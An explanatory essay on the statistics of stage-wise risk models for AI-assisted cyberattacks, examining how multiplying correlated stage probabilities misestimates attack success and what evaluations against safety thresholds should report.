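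Repeated attempts do not reverse the error in expected harm. The expected number of successes is the number of attempts times the joint success rate, even if the attempts depend on each other. In the illustration, ten attempts produce 3.3 successes on average, compared with 1.3 according to the product. So for ten attempts on one instance, the product overestimates the chance of at least one success and underestimates the number of successes. Murray and colleagues want their method to provide both the annual chance of an incident and its expected impact, and this error could push the two in opposite directions. (If a second break-in at the same company does no further damage, the number of successes is the wrong measure of harm.)

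Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) apply the method to nine kinds of cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They divide each attack into up to 14 tactics, such as gaining access or moving between machines, all of which must succeed. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated AI's effect on one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small business, and language models playing experts estimated its effect on the others. The estimates for each tactic assume that the previous tactic succeeded and that the attacker's AI can solve benchmark tasks up to a certain difficulty.

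Murray and colleagues argue that conditioning on the previous tactic is enough because the attack fails if any tactic fails, but this follows only if success at one tactic guarantees success at all the earlier ones. If the agent in the mixture attempts every stage on every instance, it passes each later stage 75% of the time when it passed the one before. Multiplying these rates gives 0.6 × 0.75³, or 0.253, instead of the correct 0.332. The experts may in practice have imagined that all the earlier tactics had succeeded, which would avoid this error.

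They also say that conditioning on benchmark scores helps account for correlation between steps. It should help with correlation that comes from the AI, since a stronger model is probably better at most steps. But it cannot account for some targets being easier than others at every step, as in the mixture, where the agent is always the same and all the dependence comes from the instances. Each scenario specifies the type of attacker and target, which removes some of this variation, but small businesses still differ greatly in how well they protect themselves.

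The general method offers two further ways to represent dependence. An analyst can add a shared cause, such as the attacker's skill, that affects several steps. If the cause is unknown, a copula can link the steps without changing each step's own probability. Murray and colleagues used neither in the cyber models, for simplicity. They also left out the link between the chance of success and the number of attackers, although easier attacks should attract more people. The models don't represent partial success either, so they would count an intrusion as a success even though the intruder might have left traces that make later detection more likely.

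The cyber models do account for disagreement between experts. Each round of the simulation takes all its estimates from one expert, so an optimistic expert's high estimates multiply together instead of being averaged with other experts' estimates at each step.

When an attacker needs only one of several techniques to work, the cyber models treat the techniques as independent, so shared difficulty makes their estimates too high. Suppose half of networks are easy and half are hard, and each of two ways in works on 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones, or 60% overall. If the two were independent, at least one would work on 84% of networks, but the true figure is 75%. The same model can therefore give estimates that are too low where every step must succeed and too high where any one technique is enough. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

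Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use similar models to compare AI companies' rules for dangerous capabilities. They define the probability of each phase of a cyberattack as conditional on all earlier phases, which would make the product of the probabilities exact, but they also say that the model neglects correlation between stages. Whether it does depends on how the experts estimated the probabilities. For one important pathway, the probabilities come from SaferAI's ransomware scenario, and their product is about 0.084.

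Anterola and colleagues replace this product with a direct count in their estimates of harm. Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 runs on The Last Ones. The two figures describe different attacks, so the gap between them does not measure the error in the product. The count requires no assumption about dependence between stages, but it comes from a single simulated network.

Their model of biological attacks takes more account of dependence by conditioning each stage on the attacker's expertise, because a team with the laboratory skill for one stage is more likely to have it for the next. It also allows for alternative routes at some stages, since a model with only one route would underestimate the chance of success. But Anterola and colleagues say it is still disputed whether experts' estimates capture the dependence between stages, and they do not calculate a probability for the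 whole attack.

Jackson and colleagues, three of whom also worked on SaferAI's cyber models, say that most current risk models assume their parameters are independent. They call this assumption "rarely justified", because an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at avoiding detection. But they also say that estimating the correlation between every pair of parameters could add more uncertainty than it removes, which is a good reason to keep risk models small.

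*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* suggests that each step in a pathway could have its own realistic evaluation, which would reduce reliance on expert judgement. But measuring each step from a reference start state would give marginal rates, and the pathway model would need conditional ones.

### The "multiple-stage fallacy"

Forecasters who multiply judged probabilities face a similar problem. *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, illustrates it with a forecast by the election analyst Nate Silver. Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the 2016 Republican nomination and gave each a 50% chance, which makes 1 in 64 overall. After Trump passed four, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

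Yudkowsky mainly argues that each probability should be conditional on success at all the earlier stages. In a passage quoted in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), he suggests that Silver probably pictured the later stages using his original view of Trump. A candidate who has already won several contests is likely stronger than that view implied, just as an agent that has passed three stages is probably working on an easy instance.

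The market price is only limited evidence for this criticism, because traders in March knew much more than just the fact that Trump had passed four stages. Even if 74% is the right conditional probability, keeping 50% for each of the first four stages would raise the original forecast only from 1.6% to 4.6%. Yudkowsky acknowledged that a low initial probability might have been reasonable.

A common reply is that multiplying stages is not a fallacy. The chain rule is a theorem, and it gives the right answer if every stage is necessary and every probability is conditional on success at the earlier stages. On this view, the mistakes are to treat optional stages as required and to ignore what earlier successes reveal about later ones. Both mistakes can arise in agent tests. An agent may find a route that skips a milestone, and starting it from a reference state may yield a success rate that isn't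 conditional on its own earlier successes.

The reply is correct about the mathematics, but people may find it hard to give properly conditional estimates. In the mixture, the correct conditional rates are 0.60, 0.75, 0.84 and 0.88. Someone who refused to go above 0.75 for fear of overconfidence would get a product of 0.253 instead of 0.332. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* warns that people who avoid high conditional probabilities can make almost anything look impossible by adding stages. For example, ten stages at 0.8 each have a product of 0.11.

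The opposite mistake is possible when only one of several events has to happen. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* draws this parallel. For example, treating the ten attempts on one instance as independent makes at least one success look too likely.

A forecaster can estimate the probability of the whole event separately and investigate any large difference from the product of the stage estimates. Raising every later estimate would not be a safe fix, because full runs can also make later stages harder.

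### What a stage-wise evaluation should report

A list of stage rates does not contain enough information for a safety decision. The following worked illustration uses the four-stage task from the previous section, but supposes that the evaluator tested only two stages on each instance and never ran the whole task:

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Kind of stage rate | Marginal, 0.7125 for each stage |
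| Start states | Human-written solutions, with an empty context window at each stage |
| Population of instances | Simulated networks from one generator, not a sample of real companies |
| Joint data | Each pair of stages tested on the same instances, with both passed on 61.7%; no complete runs |
| Range under plausible dependence | 0.425 to 0.617, ignoring sampling error; the product is 0.258 |
| Decision threshold | Stronger safeguards if a single attempt succeeds at least 30% of the time; the whole range is above this |

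An evaluator who reported only the product would conclude that the agent was below the threshold. The range from the pairwise limits described earlier lies above the threshold, so it supports the opposite decision, although it does not give the exact success rate. If the threshold were 0.5, it would fall inside the range, and the evaluator would need more data. If it were 0.75, the stage rates alone would be enough to conclude that the agent was below it, because the joint rate could not exceed 0.7125 unless stages were easier in a full run than in the tests.

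The entry for start states can also change the decision, because the range does not account for the effects of a full run. If a full run reduced success at each later stage by 27% on every instance, as in an earlier illustration, the range would fall to 0.17–0.24, below the threshold of 0.3. The evaluator should therefore do some full runs before relying on the range.

A decision needs a more precise estimate when the estimate is close to the threshold. Using assumptions they call illustrative, Anterola and colleagues calculate that public access to a model like Mythos Preview could add about $68 billion a year in expected cybercrime damage. They compare this with a reference level of $1 billion, so an error of a factor of two or three would not change the conclusion. But under some assumptions, their estimate for access restricted to vetted users is within a factor of two of the reference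 level, so a similar error could change the conclusion.

The threshold should also specify whether it applies to the lower or upper confidence limit. Anterola and colleagues propose requiring stronger safeguards when the lower confidence limit for a model's completion rate on The Last Ones is above zero. They intend this to prevent a single noisy result from deciding the outcome, but the lower limit is above zero after any success, so one success in ten runs would still be enough. If a model failed all ten runs, the rule would not require stronger safeguards, although the model's true success rate could be as high as 31% at the 95% confidence level. An evaluator who wants to show that a model is safe should compare the upper limit with the threshold.

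Many companies have not set thresholds precise enough for this comparison. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the safety policies of 12 AI companies. All of them scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and their thresholds often used words such as "severe" without measurable conditions. An evaluator can still report where the decision would change. In the example, if the start states made no difference, the range would justify stronger safeguards for any threshold up to 0.425, but not for a threshold above 0.617.
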